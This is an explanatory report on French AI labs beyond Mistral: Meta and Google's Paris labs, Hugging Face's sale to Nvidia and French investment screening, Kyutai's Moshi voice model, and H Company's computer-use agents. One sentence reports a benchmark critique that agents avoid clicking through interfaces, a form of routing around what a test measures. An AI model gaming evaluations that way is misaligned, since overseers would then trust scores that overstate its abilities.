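# French AI labs beyond Mistral: Kyutai, H Company, LightOn, Hugging Face and the Paris labs of Meta and Google

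## What makes an AI lab French: Meta and Google in Paris, and the sale of Hugging Face

France's best-known AI company is Mistral AI, which develops large language models. The country has several other AI organisations, most of them in Paris. Kyutai is a non-profit laboratory, funded by private donors, that works on voice models and publishes what it makes. H Company sells computer-use agents, models that operate software as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. LightOn, which is listed on the Paris stock exchange, supplies businesses and public bodies with AI that they can run on their own machines. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. Meta and Google DeepMind each have a research lab in Paris. AMI Labs, which the French scientist Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, builds world models, which predict how an environment will change,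 including in response to actions.

Ministers, journalists and the labs themselves describe this group as French, open and sovereign. Sovereign AI is AI that a country or organisation can keep using and controlling without depending on a foreign supplier or foreign law. "Open" has several meanings that people often confuse. A model has open weights if anyone may download and run its trained parameters, whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code. An open-source model is released with the code, the information about its data and the licence that others need to study, change and share it. Open science means publishing the research itself (papers, code and usually weights) so that others can check and build on it. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, had open weights but was not open source, because Meta withheld the training data and its licence required any company with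 more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

A lab can be called French because of who founded it, where its researchers work, where it is incorporated or who owns it. Newspapers usually go by the founders. The country where the researchers work gains from their skills, their teaching and any companies they later start. The place of incorporation determines which government and courts have authority over the company, and its owners decide whether to sell it, move it or shut it down. Mistral is French by the first three criteria, while most of the other labs are French by only some of them.

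### Meta and Google in Paris

In June 2015 Facebook, now Meta, opened a Paris branch of FAIR, its fundamental AI research lab, which already had branches in California and New York. LeCun, who had made his career in the United States, directed FAIR at the time. In January 2018 the company promised the Paris lab another €10 million to increase its researchers and engineers from 30 to 60 by 2022 and its doctoral students from 10 to 40.

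Those students came largely through CIFRE, a French state scheme for industrial doctorates. A company hires a student for three years, a university or public laboratory supervises the thesis, and the state pays the company a yearly subsidy, which was €14,000 for many years. French public money so helped train researchers on Meta's payroll. Guillaume Lample, Alexandre Défossez and Neil Zeghidour all did their doctorates jointly at FAIR Paris and a French institution. Lample later co-founded Mistral, and the other two co-founded Kyutai. Google's Paris researchers have also taken on CIFRE students.

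The Paris lab produced some of FAIR's most influential work. In 2021, Mathilde Caron and colleagues, working with the French computer science institute Inria, published DINO, a method for training image models without human labels. In 2022, Défossez and colleagues published EnCodec, a network that compresses sound into short sequences of codes. A team based largely in Paris built LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released in February 2023. The 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger, on most of the tests the team ran. Meta at first gave the weights only to approved researchers, but they leaked within about a week and developers began to build on them.

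Google announced a Paris research centre in January 2018. Two months later DeepMind, the London company that Google owned but ran separately, announced its own Paris lab under Rémi Munos, who came from Inria. Google merged its two AI research arms into Google DeepMind in April 2023. In February 2024 Google opened a building in Paris for about 300 researchers and engineers, including staff from other parts of the company. DeepMind's Paris researchers had a large part in DeepNash, a 2022 system that learned to play Stratego at the level of human experts. Stratego is a board game in which players cannot see what each other's pieces are.

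The Paris labs of Meta and Google are French only by location. Meta and Google's parent Alphabet are American companies with American founders and mainly American management, so executives in California decide how large the labs are and what they work on. In 2025, for example, Meta placed FAIR inside a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and in October it cut about 600 jobs from the division, including some at FAIR. LeCun left around the end of the year. Google's lab has moved closer to products. Armand Joulin, who co-wrote the LLaMA paper, joined Google DeepMind and led work on Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models.

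Most of the people who left these labs have stayed in Paris. Hervé Jégou and Défossez went from Meta to Kyutai, as did Edouard Grave after working at Apple, and Zeghidour came from Google DeepMind. Four of H Company's five founders, Laurent Sifre, Julien Perolat, Karl Tuyls and Daan Wierstra, had also worked at DeepMind. The best argument for counting the American labs as a French asset is that they paid researchers well enough to keep them in Paris until French employers could compete. But nobody knows how many of the same people would have founded companies sooner, or gone abroad, if Meta and Google had never come.

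AMI Labs also came out of this movement. LeCun chairs it, and its chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who worked at FAIR before founding the medical software firm Nabla. Laurent Solly, Meta's former head for Europe, and the researchers Michael Rabbat and Pascale Fung also came from Meta. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, which the blog post *Nvidia buys Hugging Face and France had nothing to sell* describes as the largest seed round in European history. The post lists Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment firm as lead investors and the American chipmaker Nvidia among the other backers. AMI has a French founder and a Paris headquarters, but most of its money comes from abroad. Other foreign developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, have opened Paris offices, mainly to serve customers.

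### Hugging Face, founded in New York

Hugging Face is harder to classify. Its founders, Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, are all French, but they started the company in 2016 in New York, where Delangue already lived. Their first product was a chatbot for teenagers, which a Wall Street Journal article republished by The Currency called "sassy". In late 2018, the company published a version of Google's language model BERT for PyTorch, the programming framework that many researchers preferred. This was far more popular with developers than the chatbot had been with teenagers. The company expanded the code into a general library, added a site where anyone could upload a model, and dropped the chatbot.

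By September 2026 the site had more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. Most of it is free. Its revenue comes mainly from data storage, renting out computing power for running models, and management tools, according to *Hugging Face, the French start-up that became AI’s warehouse*, an AFP profile published by TechCentral.ie. Estrada (2026), writing in *Fortune*, put that revenue at roughly $150 million a year.

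Hugging Face has ties to France. It joined Station F, the Paris start-up incubator, and Delangue says that "a big part of the team is French". In 2025 it bought Pollen Robotics, a maker of humanoid robots in Bordeaux. The French state gave the company its greatest help in 2021 and 2022, when Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, most of them volunteers. They set out to show that people outside the big companies could build a very large language model in public. They built BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, and trained it on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. They used Jean Zay, a supercomputer the French state provides for public research. The training run lasted about three and a half months and used roughly a million hours of processor time, according to *Nvidia buys Hugging Face and France had nothing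 to sell*.

BLOOM is a good example of open science. The team published its papers, code, weights and a detailed account of the data. The model does not meet the usual standard for open source, because its licence forbids a list of harmful uses. France's contribution would survive any sale of Hugging Face, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them.

On the two legal tests the company is American. Podesta, in *Où sont les banques ?*, an opinion piece by the head of another AI firm, notes that users of the site sign a contract with Hugging Face, Inc., a Delaware corporation, under New York law. The French company is a Paris subsidiary with €10,000 of share capital, and the American parent is its president. Podesta also lists the funding rounds:

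| Year | Amount raised | Investors |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $15 million | Lux Capital (lead), A.Capital, Betaworks |
| 2021 | $40 million | Addition (lead), Lux Capital, A.Capital, Betaworks |
| 2022 | $100 million | Lux Capital (lead), Sequoia, Coatue, Addition and others |
| 2023 | $235 million | Salesforce, Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm, IBM and others |

The exact shareholdings are not public, but AFP also reports that the largest sums came from Americans. French politicians have still claimed the company as French. In October 2025 the member of parliament Emmanuelle Hoffman asked the government how it would use public purchasing to support technological sovereignty. In his reply, the industry minister, Sébastien Martin, named Hugging Face alongside Mistral among France's leading AI players, according to the Assemblée nationale's record, *Préférence européenne en matière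 de commande publique*.

### The sale to Nvidia

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000, about 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue. About $11.9 billion of that goes to shareholders, and up to $1 billion in Nvidia stock is meant to keep employees from leaving. Hajdari (2026), in *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn*, ranks the deal as Nvidia's second-biggest ever. Delangue had made the first approach. Months earlier Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia because it feared that such a large shareholder would sway its decisions.

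Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the platform would stay open to the whole industry, keep accepting models from every developer, and support rival chips and all cloud providers. He also said that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to build on the site or deploy through it. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks these commitments, finds all but the hardware promise in Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, and traces that one only to Huang's own account.

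Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep at least part of its promise. In Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek estimates that seven companies provide about 70% of Nvidia's revenue. Axios adds that some of its biggest customers, including Google and Amazon, are becoming competitors in chips. Cheap open models create more buyers of computing power, so Nvidia gains from a site that hosts everyone's models. It gains much less from making the site work equally well with competitors' chips, so that part of the promise will be hardest to keep. In the same article, Forrester analyst Naveen Chhabra warns that, as owner, Nvidia would see which models and datasets are gaining ground weeks before the public does. It could use that knowledge without breaking any promise in its announcement.

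France's economy minister, Roland Lescure, called the deal "a wake-up call" before it was official. He warned that European companies that cannot find enough capital at home will look for it elsewhere. Delangue presented the sale as good for France, saying that Nvidia was likely to spend more there and that French employees were likely to reinvest their gains in European technology.

### What French investment screening can reach

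Lescure's ministry screens foreign takeovers. The economy minister must approve certain foreign purchases of sensitive businesses, and may refuse them or attach conditions. Investors and companies filed 392 cases in 2024, up from 309 the year before, according to Vie publique, the government's public information site. But *Nvidia buys Hugging Face and France had nothing to sell* argues that in this deal the ministry could examine, at best, the Paris subsidiary with its offices and employment contracts.

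The official rules support the first half of that claim. The Direction générale du Trésor's *Lignes directrices relatives au contrôle des investissements étrangers en France* (2025), the Treasury's guide to the procedure, sets three conditions a deal must meet to be screened. The investor must be foreign, the target must be an entity under French law, and its activity must involve public authority, public order, public security or national defence. A decree in the Journal officiel (2023) widened the second condition to cover registered French branches of foreign companies, but not their parent companies. Hugging Face, Inc., the parent, is a Delaware corporation, so the minister cannot screen it as a target in its own right.

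The rules could still apply to the subsidiary, because they also cover indirect purchases. The law firm Dechert explains in its *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) that an investor who takes control of a company holding more than 25% of the votes in a French firm has indirectly crossed the threshold in that firm and must seek authorisation. Nvidia would acquire the Paris subsidiary this way. That leaves the third condition, whether the subsidiary does anything sensitive.

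French law on foreign investment is narrower than the political talk suggests. AI is on the official list of critical technologies, but the listing covers only research and development intended for use in a sensitive activity such as defence or essential infrastructure. In May 2025 two members of parliament proposed adding digital platforms and AI as sectors in their own right (Jolivet and de Lépinau, 2025, *Rapport d'information sur l'évaluation du contrôle des investissements étrangers en France*). A site for sharing models does not fit the existing list well, though particular contracts or projects at the Paris office might qualify. The €10,000 of share capital does not settle the question, because it is a formality and indicates little about what a company's staff do or what software it owns.

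When a French subsidiary does qualify for review, the minister's refusal can end the purchase of the whole parent company. In October 2023 France refused to let the American manufacturer Flowserve take over the French subsidiaries of Velan, a Canadian valve maker, one of which supplied France's nuclear submarines. Flowserve then gave up buying Velan altogether. The blog post is right about what the ministry may examine, but its conclusion that France is powerless is hasty. The state's leverage depends on how sensitive the French subsidiary is and how badly the buyer needs it. Nothing publicly known about Hugging Face's Paris subsidiary suggests that it is as sensitive as a supplier to nuclear submarines.

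The state has more room to intervene when a company is under French law. When the American fund Carlyle offered €500 million for Ciril Group, a Lyon firm that makes software for local authorities, the ministry screened the deal and judged the risks from the firm's data hosting to be limited. In its reply in the Assemblée nationale's *Éventuel rachat de Cyril Group par Carlyle*, the government added that the public investment bank Bpifrance was also to take a stake, with the stated aim of keeping most of the capital French.

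Competition law applies regardless of where a company is incorporated, and the most visible scrutiny of the Nvidia deal has come from competition authorities. On 28 October 2026 Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) notes that Nvidia faces a separate antitrust investigation in France. *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reports that, a day after the Reuters report, the department had announced neither a challenge nor a "second request", the formal demand for documents that opens an in-depth merger review.

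Huang, who had made the promises, left his post as Nvidia's chief executive two weeks later, on 12 November. Delangue responded by restating Hugging Face's commitment to open-source AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, effective 1 December. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, if regulators allow it.

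## Open science in practice: Kyutai and its voice model Moshi

Kyutai has a stronger claim to be French than Hugging Face because its researchers work in Paris and French companies provide most of its money. Three donors launched it at Station F on 17 November 2023: Xavier Niel, founder of the telecoms group iliad; Rodolphe Saadé, head of the shipping company CMA CGM; and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Iliad and CMA CGM contributed €100 million each. CMA CGM's *Launch of Kyutai* gives the total as nearly €300 million "already invested", but Paquette (2026) writes in *Kyutai, le labo IA à but non lucratif* that the founders promised to invest €300 million by 2027. Scaleway, an iliad subsidiary, supplies the computing power.

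Kyutai began with six researchers and has stayed small. In late 2024, Filloux found about twenty staff on one floor of a seventeenth-century mansion in the Marais (*Kyutai, le commando français contre l'IA américaine*, 2024). Co-founder Alexandre Défossez said the lab had 22 people, including interns, in Journal du Net's *Kyutai créera plusieurs world models selon les cas d'usage* (2026), though Paquette counted about thirty researchers that September. The lab started with voice and has since added other subjects. Its releases include Hibiki, which translates speech while the speaker is still talking, and MIRA, a world model of the video game Rocket League.

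At its launch, Kyutai promised to share the "models, codes and technical details" of every project with everyone. Moshi, its first and best-known model, is the clearest example of what that promise has meant.

### How Moshi works

Most voice assistants are a chain of separate programs that detect when the user has stopped speaking, transcribe the words, write a reply with a language model, and read it aloud. In *Moshi*, Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) list three faults in this design: the delays add up to several seconds, the transcript loses tone of voice and background sounds, and the chain assumes that people take turns, although overlapping speech makes up 10 to 20% of speaking time in real conversations. Moshi replaces the chain with one full-duplex speech model, which listens and speaks at the same time. A team of eight built it in six months, and Kyutai (2024) presented it publicly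 on 3 July 2024.

A language model predicts the next item in a sequence from a fixed vocabulary. Sound has no such vocabulary, so Kyutai built Mimi. Like Meta's EnCodec, it is a neural audio codec, which converts sound into discrete tokens and back. Mimi takes in 24,000 measurements of the sound wave per second, divides them into 80-millisecond frames (12.5 per second), and condenses each frame into a list of 512 numbers. It then approximates that list by choosing one entry from each of eight codebooks, which are tables of 2,048 entries. The entry from the first codebook mainly records which speech sounds are present. The other seven record what the voice and the room sound like. The first of these seven gives a rough version, and each of the rest corrects the error that remains.

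Picking one entry out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. The whole stream therefore needs

12.5 frames per second × 8 codebooks × 11 bits = 1,100 bits per second,

or 1.1 kilobits. The same sound uncompressed, at the usual 16 bits per measurement, takes 384 kilobits per second, about 350 times as much. Little of the quality is lost. Twenty listeners compared clips with the originals on a scale from 0 to 100 and gave Mimi 81.0. They gave 74.3 to SpeechTokenizer, an earlier codec running at nearly four times the bitrate, and 90.6 to the original recordings.

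The conversational part of Moshi handles three streams at once: the user's audio (eight tokens per frame), Moshi's own audio (another eight) and the text of what Moshi is saying (one). Processing these 17 tokens one after another would be too slow. Even a single voice produces 100 tokens per second, so five minutes would take 30,000 steps. Moshi divides the work between two transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The large one, with 7 billion parameters, takes one step per frame, so five minutes takes it 3,750 steps. It reads all the earlier frames and condenses them into a vector, *z*. The small one then predicts the current frame's audio tokens one by one, each from *z* and the tokens already chosen for that frame.

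During a conversation, the user's tokens come from the microphone and Moshi generates the rest. Both audio streams run continuously, so the model needs no signal to mark whose turn it is. While the user talks, Moshi usually generates near-silence, but it can also murmur agreement or interrupt.

The large transformer started out as Helium, a text model that Kyutai trained on 2.1 trillion tokens of English. The text stream lets Moshi draw on what Helium learned. In each frame, the model predicts a piece of text and then the matching sound, a method the team calls "inner monologue". English speech needs three or four text tokens per second, so about 65% of the text stream is padding.

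Moshi's theoretical delay is 160 milliseconds. Half of that is the 80 milliseconds Mimi must wait for a frame to be complete before encoding it. The other half is there because Moshi's speech proved more intelligible when it generated the seven tokens for voice and acoustics one frame after the token for speech sounds. Computation brings the total to about 200 milliseconds on a single Nvidia L4 chip, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). People take 230 milliseconds on average to reply to each other.

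Kyutai taught Moshi to converse in stages. The model first trained on 7 million hours of audio, mostly English, in which all speakers share one track. Software then artificially separated the speakers into two streams. The model next trained on 2,000 hours of telephone calls with each caller on a separate channel, from which it could learn real interruptions and overlaps. Finally, more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversations taught it to act as an assistant, always in the voice of the same actor.

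### Results and safety tests

Kyutai tested Moshi's knowledge mainly with three sets of spoken questions. SpeechGPT and Spectron, two earlier speech models, write out a full answer before speaking it, which rules out live conversation. Helium answered the same questions in writing. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Web Questions | Llama Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
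| SpeechGPT | 6.5 | 21.6 | 14.8 |
| Spectron | 6.1 | 22.9 | not reported |
| Moshi without inner monologue | 9.2 | 21.0 | 7.3 |
| Moshi | 26.6 | 62.3 | 22.8 |
| Helium (text only) | 32.3 | 75.0 | 56.4 |

The inner monologue roughly triples Moshi's accuracy and adds one token per frame. But in learning to speak, the model lost some of its knowledge, or at least some of its ability to use it. The gap with Helium is widest on TriviaQA. Défossez and colleagues found that Moshi did poorly on TriviaQA questions that ran to several sentences or used the syntax of written English, which its training conversations rarely contained.

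The team also had Moshi generate both sides of telephone conversations and compared them with real ones. At Moshi's most coherent setting, the two voices overlapped for 1.2 seconds per minute, compared with 3.3 in the real calls. A more random setting raised the overlap to 4.1 seconds, closer to the real figure, but the words made less sense.

Moshi's safety results were mixed. On ALERT, a set of prompts about hate, crime, self-harm and similar subjects, it scored 83.05 out of 100, compared with 99.18 for GPT-4 and 75.45 for Mistral's early open model. Moshi came eighth of eleven, though the paper places it in the middle of the ranking. The paper's conclusion that Moshi is satisfactorily safe "by not generating toxic content" is too generous. The test also covered only the text, so it could not detect a threatening or mocking tone.

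A speech model can memorise voices and background music as well as words. The team took the 16-second clip that occurred most often in the training data and counted how often Moshi reproduced it exactly. At normal settings, an early version did so in 0.13 to 0.19% of unprompted attempts, and in more than 98% when given the first three seconds. The count fell to zero after the team removed frequently repeated clips from the data, but the test did not cover recordings that appear only a few times. Training Moshi for conversation also stopped the reproductions, though the team warns that further training, which anyone who downloads the weights can do, could undo this.

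The team failed to find a way to watermark generated speech with a hidden mark that software could recognise later. It first tried AudioSeal, a method from Meta. AudioSeal's detector gave marked ten-second clips an average score of 0.9999, but after one pass through Mimi the score fell to 0.08, no higher than for unmarked speech. The team then tried to put the mark into the choice of tokens, as some text watermarks do. This also failed, because turning tokens into sound and back changes many of them. Even a robust watermark might not survive an open release. According to the paper, users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its watermark by disabling one line of code.

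### Knowledge and reasoning after Moshi

From the start, Kyutai described Moshi's knowledge as "deliberately limited". Kyutai's *Unmute* (2025) added that Moshi could not match text models at calling other software, reasoning, or learning from examples given during a conversation. Unmute returned to the chain design, adding Kyutai's speech recognition and speech synthesis to any text model. This gives up some of Moshi's speed and naturalness to gain the text model's abilities.

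The lab has also tried to improve full-duplex models directly. MoshiRAG, released in April 2026, sends hard questions to a text model while the conversation continues. In June, Kyutai's *Post-training speech models for better interactivity* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to the back-and-forth of conversation. In this method, a model tries different responses, and training makes the ones that score well more likely.

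Because the weights were public, other researchers could work on the same weaknesses. In *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025), Shih, Raj and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained Moshi to write out its reasoning in the text stream before answering aloud. This raised its accuracy on spoken reasoning tasks by a factor of 2.4 on average. Reasoning first makes the user wait, so they also trained the model to start reasoning before the user finished the question.

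In September 2026 Kyutai released Voice of Reason, a voice model that solves arithmetic problems read aloud. The details here come from *Kyutai lance Voice of Reason, un modèle vocal natif* (2026), by the automated news service Le Fil IA. Kyutai started from GLM-4-Voice-9B, a Chinese open-weight model, and trained it on about 150,000 problems that another Chinese model had reworded for speech. It then applied reinforcement learning, using the model that had reworded the problems to judge the answers. Accuracy on a spoken version of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 27.3% to 77.1%.

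The gain is large, but Voice of Reason still trails its competitors. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, which handles speech, text and images, scored 94.6%, and a chain built around a text model scored 95.7%. Voice of Reason also lost much of its general knowledge in training. Kyutai did not start from Moshi, so the result shows that its training method works, but not that a full-duplex model can reason equally well.

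### What Kyutai publishes and what it keeps

Moshi's weights are open under a CC-BY licence, which lets anyone use and change the model, even commercially, as long as they credit Kyutai. Moshi is also good open science, because the paper explains the design in enough detail for others to build on and reports failures such as the watermarking tests.

*On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls Moshi the first open-source system of its kind to hold spoken conversations in real time. Moshi does not meet the stricter definition of open source because of its training data. The Moshi paper names the sources of Helium's text, down to the individual web crawls, but describes the 7 million hours of audio only as "readily available audio content". Outsiders therefore cannot retrain the model from scratch or find out whose voices it was trained on. Défossez told Journal du Net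 that, as far as he knew, Kyutai was the only leading research lab that was entirely open. That is hard to accept, since the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has published the full training data of its OLMo language models.

Kyutai's promise covered models, code and technical details but did not mention data. Kyutai made an exception to it for voice cloning. Kyutai TTS, a text-to-speech model released in July 2025, can imitate a voice from a ten-second sample. Kyutai published the model but withheld the component that extracts a voice from a sample, explaining that people's voices should be cloned only with their consent. Users could instead choose from a catalogue of ready-made voices.

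Six months later Kyutai released Pocket TTS, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop processor, and this time it included the cloning component. It offers one version with cloning and one without, and users must accept its terms before they can download the version with cloning. Withholding the component in 2025 had made cloning technically difficult, whereas the terms only forbid misuse, and Kyutai cannot check whose voice someone copies on their own computer. However, withholding the component may never have prevented much harm, because other developers' open models could already clone voices.

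Other developers have widely used Kyutai's published work. *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (Ohashi, Iizuka and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese version of Moshi developed at Nagoya University. The main training run took 36 hours on 128 older Nvidia chips. Listeners rated the model above an earlier full-duplex design trained on the same Japanese data but well below real speech, which scored 4.5 out of 5 for naturalness against the model's 2.7. Défossez says that Nvidia built its voice model PersonaPlex on Moshi, and that Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen team have reused Kyutai's speech models. This openness gives France no special advantage, because Nvidia and Meta can use Kyutai's research as freely as any French start-up and have far more computing power to develop it.

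### A non-profit with a commercial arm

As a non-profit, Kyutai can earn money but must put any surplus back into its work. Three newer organisations have grown out of the lab, each with a different approach to profit.

Gradium is an ordinary start-up that some of Kyutai's researchers founded in 2025 to sell voice AI. Its chief executive is Kyutai co-founder Neil Zeghidour. It raised €60 million from investors including Niel, Saadé and Schmidt, who funded Kyutai's research as donors and can now profit from Gradium as shareholders. This is not improper, and competitors can use the same published models, but Gradium has the advantage of employing people who made them.

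KE:SAI is a non-profit that Kyutai set up in May 2026 with the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German research centre. Kyutai provided the initial funding. KE:SAI has offices in Tübingen and Paris and works on AI for robots and vehicles. Its first goal is to build a fully open set of self-driving software, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Kyutai and ELLIS Tübingen launch KE:SAI* (2026). One of its founders, Bernhard Schölkopf, was named to Kyutai's scientific committee when Kyutai launched.

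The third, Kyutai Transfer, is the lab's commercial subsidiary and opened in the summer of 2026. Paquette reports that its statutes allow it to sell consulting, expertise and training, and to create new ventures or buy stakes in them. A spokesperson compared it to the commercial arms of the Institut Curie, a French cancer research centre, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Paquette objects that billionaires did not create either of those. The article also discloses that Niel is a shareholder in L'Informé, which published it.

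Paquette asks whether Kyutai is following the same path as OpenAI, which started as a non-profit in 2015. OpenAI added a for-profit company in 2019 to raise capital and turned it into a public benefit corporation in 2025. Over that period, it also stopped publishing the weights of its best models. In *Kyutai, le laboratoire d’IA de Xavier Niel, se lance dans le commercial*, Musset (2026) reports Kyutai's reply that the two cases are not comparable. Kyutai says that all its work, including work done for partners, will remain open and that Transfer's income will help pay for research.

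Kyutai's models still come from the non-profit, whereas OpenAI moved its research and models into a company with outside investors. Transfer's right to buy stakes in other companies is the part of its statutes most likely to cause conflict, because a lab that owns part of a start-up has a reason to delay publishing work that would help the start-up's competitors.

The founders' funding pledge runs only to 2027, and Kyutai's research is expensive. Kyutai's *moshiko candle q8*, a technical description published with one version of Moshi, lists 1,016 Nvidia H100 chips used for training. Consulting and training fees are unlikely to cover such costs, so the lab will probably need new donations or a larger commercial business to keep its promise.

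## Sovereign AI for business: H Company and LightOn

Kyutai gives its models away, whereas H Company and LightOn have to sell theirs. Both use sovereignty as a selling point with customers that handle sensitive data. An AI product has five layers, each of which can be domestic or foreign:

- The base model is the general model that a company adapts for its product. If the weights are open, the developer cannot take back a copy that the company has already downloaded, but it can stop releasing new versions.
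- Hosting determines who holds the customer's data and who can cut off the service.
- Chips keep working once they arrive, but a foreign supplier or government can delay or block the next order.
- Capital matters because investors can sell the company or stop funding it.
- The applicable law determines which governments can demand data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American provider to hand over data it controls, even data stored in Europe.

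Every European AI company depends on foreign suppliers at some layer of its technology, because none can buy European chips that match Nvidia's. The important question for a customer is which foreign layers could stop the product from working, and how quickly.

### H Company's money and departures

H raised $220 million in May 2024, before it had a product. Jones (2025) calls this one of the largest seed rounds in history. The American venture firm Accel led the round and Amazon took part, according to BeBeez. The French investors included Xavier Niel, the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault and the state bank Bpifrance.

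Three months later, three of the five founders, Karl Tuyls, Daan Wierstra and Julien Perolat, left over "operational differences", as reported in Sifted's *Three cofounders leave French AI startup H just three months after raising* (2024). Charles Kantor, the chief executive, and Laurent Sifre, the chief technology officer, stayed. H released a test version of its first agent, Runner H, that November, but told investors without a board seat little about its plans, according to BeBeez.

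Gautier Cloix replaced Kantor in June 2025, after ten years as France director of the American data company Palantir. Sifted reported that Kantor would remain an important shareholder. The chief operating officer, Mike Benchimol, also left that summer after about ten months, according to Leprince-Ringuet.

Sifre stepped down in early 2026 and has since joined a Microsoft AI research team in Paris. His successor, Pierre-Louis Cedoz, has reportedly left too. FW.MEDIA's *POSITIVE se refinance pour poursuivre sa consolidation européenne* (2026), which cites Sifted, notes that none of H's founders remain. H had no product when investors backed it, so they were mainly betting on those five people. H has still released new models every few months, and its research team has continued without the founders who assembled it.

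### How a computer-use agent works

Programs usually exchange data through an API, a set of commands that one program offers to others. Much business software has no usable API, or has one that covers only some functions. A computer-use agent works through the screen instead, so it can in principle operate any software an employee can. H Company says such an agent needs two skills: navigation (deciding what to do next) and localisation (finding the exact point to click).

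H's 2025 web agent, Surfer-H, gives these jobs to separate modules. Suppose a user asks it to find the cheapest hotel in Lyon for a given night:

1. The software takes a screenshot of the browser.
2. A policy model reads the screenshot, the task and its notes from earlier steps. It chooses an action, such as "click the search button".
3. A localiser model looks at the same screenshot and converts "the search button" into horizontal and vertical coordinates.
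4. The software clicks there and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats.
5. When the policy model proposes an answer, a validator model compares it with the task and the screenshots. If the validator rejects the answer, it gives a reason and the agent carries on.

H trained a family of small models, Holo1, to fill these roles. The 7-billion-parameter version found the right place to click in 76.2% of cases in localisation tests, according to Amazon, which sells the models through its cloud marketplace. An agent that misses one click in four can still finish most tasks, because it can see the mistake in the next screenshot and try again.

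*Surfer-H Meets Holo1* (2025) reports a success rate of 92.2% on WebVoyager, at about $0.13 per task. WebVoyager consists of 643 tasks on 15 public websites, such as finding a recipe or comparing flights. Most of the tasks involve looking something up, and few resemble the work of an accounts department.

### Holo3 against its rivals

Holo3, released on 31 March 2026, can also operate desktop software. To train it, H had coding agents build imitation business websites, with tasks and scripts that check whether the model has completed them. In one task, the model must read equipment prices from a PDF, compare them with each employee's remaining budget, and email everyone an approval or a rejection. H filtered the resulting examples and used them for reinforcement learning.

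The main test for such models is OSWorld-Verified, which XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) presented as the successor to a 2024 benchmark. According to gentic.news, it has 369 tasks in browsers, office programs and file managers. After each task, a script checks the computer to see whether the agent succeeded. Computer science students who did not know the software well scored 72.4%, so an agent that beats their score does not necessarily outperform an experienced office worker.

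The larger Holo3 model scored 78.85%, according to H Company's *Holo3* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 75.0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 72.7%. Holo3 has 122 billion parameters but uses only 10 billion at each step, which makes it cheap to run. H charged about $3 per million output tokens, compared with $15 for GPT-5.4 and $25 for Opus 4.6. The saving on a whole task is smaller, at 40% per run compared with a general-purpose model, according to H Company's *Agents API*.

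H also built its own test of 486 business tasks and reports a lead on those that stay within one application. This result is weaker evidence than OSWorld-Verified, because H designed the test, ran most of the competing models itself, and trained Holo3 on similar imitation websites.

The lead did not last. By July H had reached 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified, according to H Company's *Computer-use Agents* (2026). In August a Chinese product, Shizai Agent, topped the OSWorld leaderboard with 90.2%, 赵 reports in *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (2026).

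Such high scores are also weaker evidence about office work than they seem. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that the older benchmarks overstate agents' abilities because their tasks are mostly static and come with clean text descriptions of the screen. On OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks, the best model completed only 20.6% in July. A month later, Cross's *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (2026) reported 73% for Simular's agent Sai and 62.57% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Steelman Labs counted only tasks completed in full, and the later scores may give credit for partial success, so the gap probably overstates a month's progress.

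Steelman Labs also complains that agents find ways to avoid clicking through the interface. H has embraced this with Holo4, which Theillard introduced on 28 September in *Holo4* (2026). Holo4 can click, write and run code, or call an API, often within the same task. This makes sense for customers, who care whether an invoice goes out and not how, but it brings H into more direct competition with the general models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

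### The models underneath

H advertises "the model, inference, harness, and RL stack we own end to end", but it built its Holo models on existing ones. H Company's *Holo3 35B A3B*, the technical description of the smaller Holo3, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as the model that H fine-tuned. Holo1 and Holo2 also started from Qwen models, as did Holo3.1, according to H Company's *Holo 3.1 9B* (2026). Holo4's two sizes, 27 billion and 35 billion parameters, match those of two Qwen models, which suggests the same origin. H also worked with Nvidia on a model that started from Nvidia's Nemotron, as H Company's *Holotron 12B* (2026) explains.

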